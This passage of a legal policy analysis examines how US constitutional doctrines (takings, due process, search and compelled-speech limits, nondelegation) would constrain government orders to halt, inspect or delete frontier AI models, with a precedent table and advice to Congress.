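The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This requirement mostly affects who bears the cost of a halt and rarely prevents one, because the owner can usually sue for money afterward.

The Supreme Court sharply distinguishes seizing property from limiting its use. During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Court ordered it to compensate the owner of one. The government also closed gold mines so that miners would move to more urgent work. In 1958, the Court awarded the owners of those mines nothing, because officials had closed the mines without taking possession of them. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court confirmed that the rule on physical seizure covers movable goods.

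The government would almost certainly have to pay for any chips or weights it seized, as the 1946 Act provided for uranium, but it usually would not have to pay a company for ordering it to leave its chips idle.

A limit on use can still be a taking. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that leaves land with no economic value is a taking unless the owner never had a right to the forbidden use. The Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation may make it worthless. For less extreme limits, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had stopped a railroad from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The railroad lost, partly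 because it could go on using the station as before.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied these ideas to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data so it could sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property. Disclosing or using the data in these ways could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It was not a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data after Congress changed the law in 1978, because the company then knew the terms and chose to apply anyway.

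Suppose a lab spends $2 billion training a model and an agency decides it is too dangerous to release. The loss is large, but the lab keeps the weights and may be able to use the model internally. The lab's expectations would matter most. If Congress had passed the licensing law before the training run began, the lab would have known that it might be refused a license. If the law came afterward, or if officials had approved the project in writing, the lab would have a better claim. The reason for the order would also matter, because courts are less sympathetic to owners whose property threatens other people.

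The nuclear industry provides a close precedent. Allied-General Nuclear Services had nearly finished a plant in South Carolina for reprocessing spent reactor fuel when President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in 1977 because he was concerned it would help nuclear weapons spread. The company sued for compensation. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled against it, reasoning that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers public safety.

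The table shows how these decisions apply to the lab's model. The closest case to a temporary halt is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The closest case to an order to delete the weights is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court held that Virginia did not have to pay owners for cedar trees it made them cut down because the trees carried a disease harmful to apple orchards.

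| Government action | Closest precedent | Would it have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Bars release permanently | Allied-General | Probably not, if the danger is real |
| Bars release for two years | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Probably not |
| Orders the lab to delete the weights | *Miller v. Schoene* | Uncertain |
| Takes the weights and runs the model itself | The 1951 coal mine case | Yes |
| Gives rivals training secrets it had promised to protect | *Monsanto* | Probably |

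*Monsanto* suggests that Congress could reduce the cost of a halt by acting early. A statute that stated its terms before the next generation of models began training would weaken most later claims for compensation. Congress might choose to compensate companies even where it doesn't have to, since they would then have less reason to fight an order or hide a model.

### Notice, hearings and emergencies

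A company can claim due process only if the government deprives it of a legally protected interest, such as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model it hasn't yet built, though money already spent might create one. They advise Congress to make licenses expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires a permanent right to one.

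The government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before revoking its license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden of further safeguards on the government.

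In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. Mark and Scher cite old cases on seizing diseased food and expect courts to apply the same principle to a dangerous model. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer parallel to an AI shutdown. Congress had let inspectors immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld this power because the law set specific standards and gave the owner a quick way to object. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the closure lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing.

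The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker protections, because its orders never lapse and the Secretary can defeat a request for reconsideration by ignoring it. Review by the D.C. Circuit may be enough for the bill to survive a constitutional challenge, but without a hearing the judges would have less evidence to consider. Adding a hearing within 30 days would remove much of the constitutional risk without slowing the first order.

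The government must also tell the company why it is issuing the order. Harvard Law Review describes the June order to Anthropic as a secret letter that came without warning. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. A halt statute could let officials withhold classified information from the notice, but probably not the whole case against the company.

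A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The Kill Switch Act's phrase "high-stakes context" might survive a vagueness challenge if the rule led only to an order and a chance to comply. It would be much more vulnerable if a company could be fined or prosecuted for what it did before the order. A research ban that covers any method with a "significant" effect on general capabilities has the same problem.

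A developer could also claim that officials singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Court held that even one person can challenge unequal treatment if it has no rational basis. Mark and Scher think AI companies would seldom win such a claim, but they advise regulators to record their reasons for treating one developer differently.

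### Inspection and compelled reports

Inspection seems the least intrusive of the five powers, but it raises two constitutional questions, the first of which concerns searches. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without consent, though this warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 it counted only four, which included mining and gun sales but not AI development. Congress could provide for quick warrants or make consent to inspections a condition of a license.

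A reporting rule may also compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the size of a training run is easier to defend because the report is factual and takes no position on a public controversy. Reporting confidentially to a regulator is also less intrusive than reporting publicly, though after *Monsanto* the government would have to keep any promise of confidentiality or risk having to compensate the company.

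### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress cannot give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in a statute's details if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving the executive branch too much discretion in only one year, 1935.

The 1954 Act shows how little guidance Congress has given an agency with broad powers. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), a Florida man objected that the AEC had not required a utility to protect its planned nuclear plant at Turkey Point against enemy attack, although Cuba was close by. The D.C. Circuit upheld the AEC's decision to leave defense against such attacks to the military. It called the Act "virtually unique in the degree to which broad responsibility is reposed" in the agency. However, the court was interpreting the statute and did not rule on whether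 Congress could constitutionally grant so much power.

An AI agency would not automatically get the same treatment. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but only in the statute's text. A law that required officials to define "frontier model" by rule would give them a stronger position than one that used the term and left them to argue about its meaning.

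The Court's latest major decision on delegation favors Congress. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, six to three, a program in which the Federal Communications Commission sets the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The majority kept the intelligible-principle test and said an agency needs more guidance when its power is broader. The three dissenters wanted stricter limits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that the nondelegation doctrine matters even less in national security and foreign policy.

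Halting a whole industry is a broad power, so Congress would be wise to name the harms that justify a halt and the factors officials must weigh. S. 5616 did this by listing biological, nuclear and other specific risks. A statute that let an agency stop any AI system "in the public interest" would probably meet the current nondelegation test, but it would give the dissenting justices a good case for changing that test.

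Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, an international division could change which research is illegal, which raises a harder question. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar arrangement in 2006, when environmentalists tried to enforce decisions that countries had made under the treaty protecting the ozone layer. The court refused to treat those decisions as binding American law, partly because letting an international body make such law would raise serious constitutional problems. Congress could avoid these problems by having a US agency adopt each change through its own rules, but the United States might then fall behind the other members or reject a change they had accepted.
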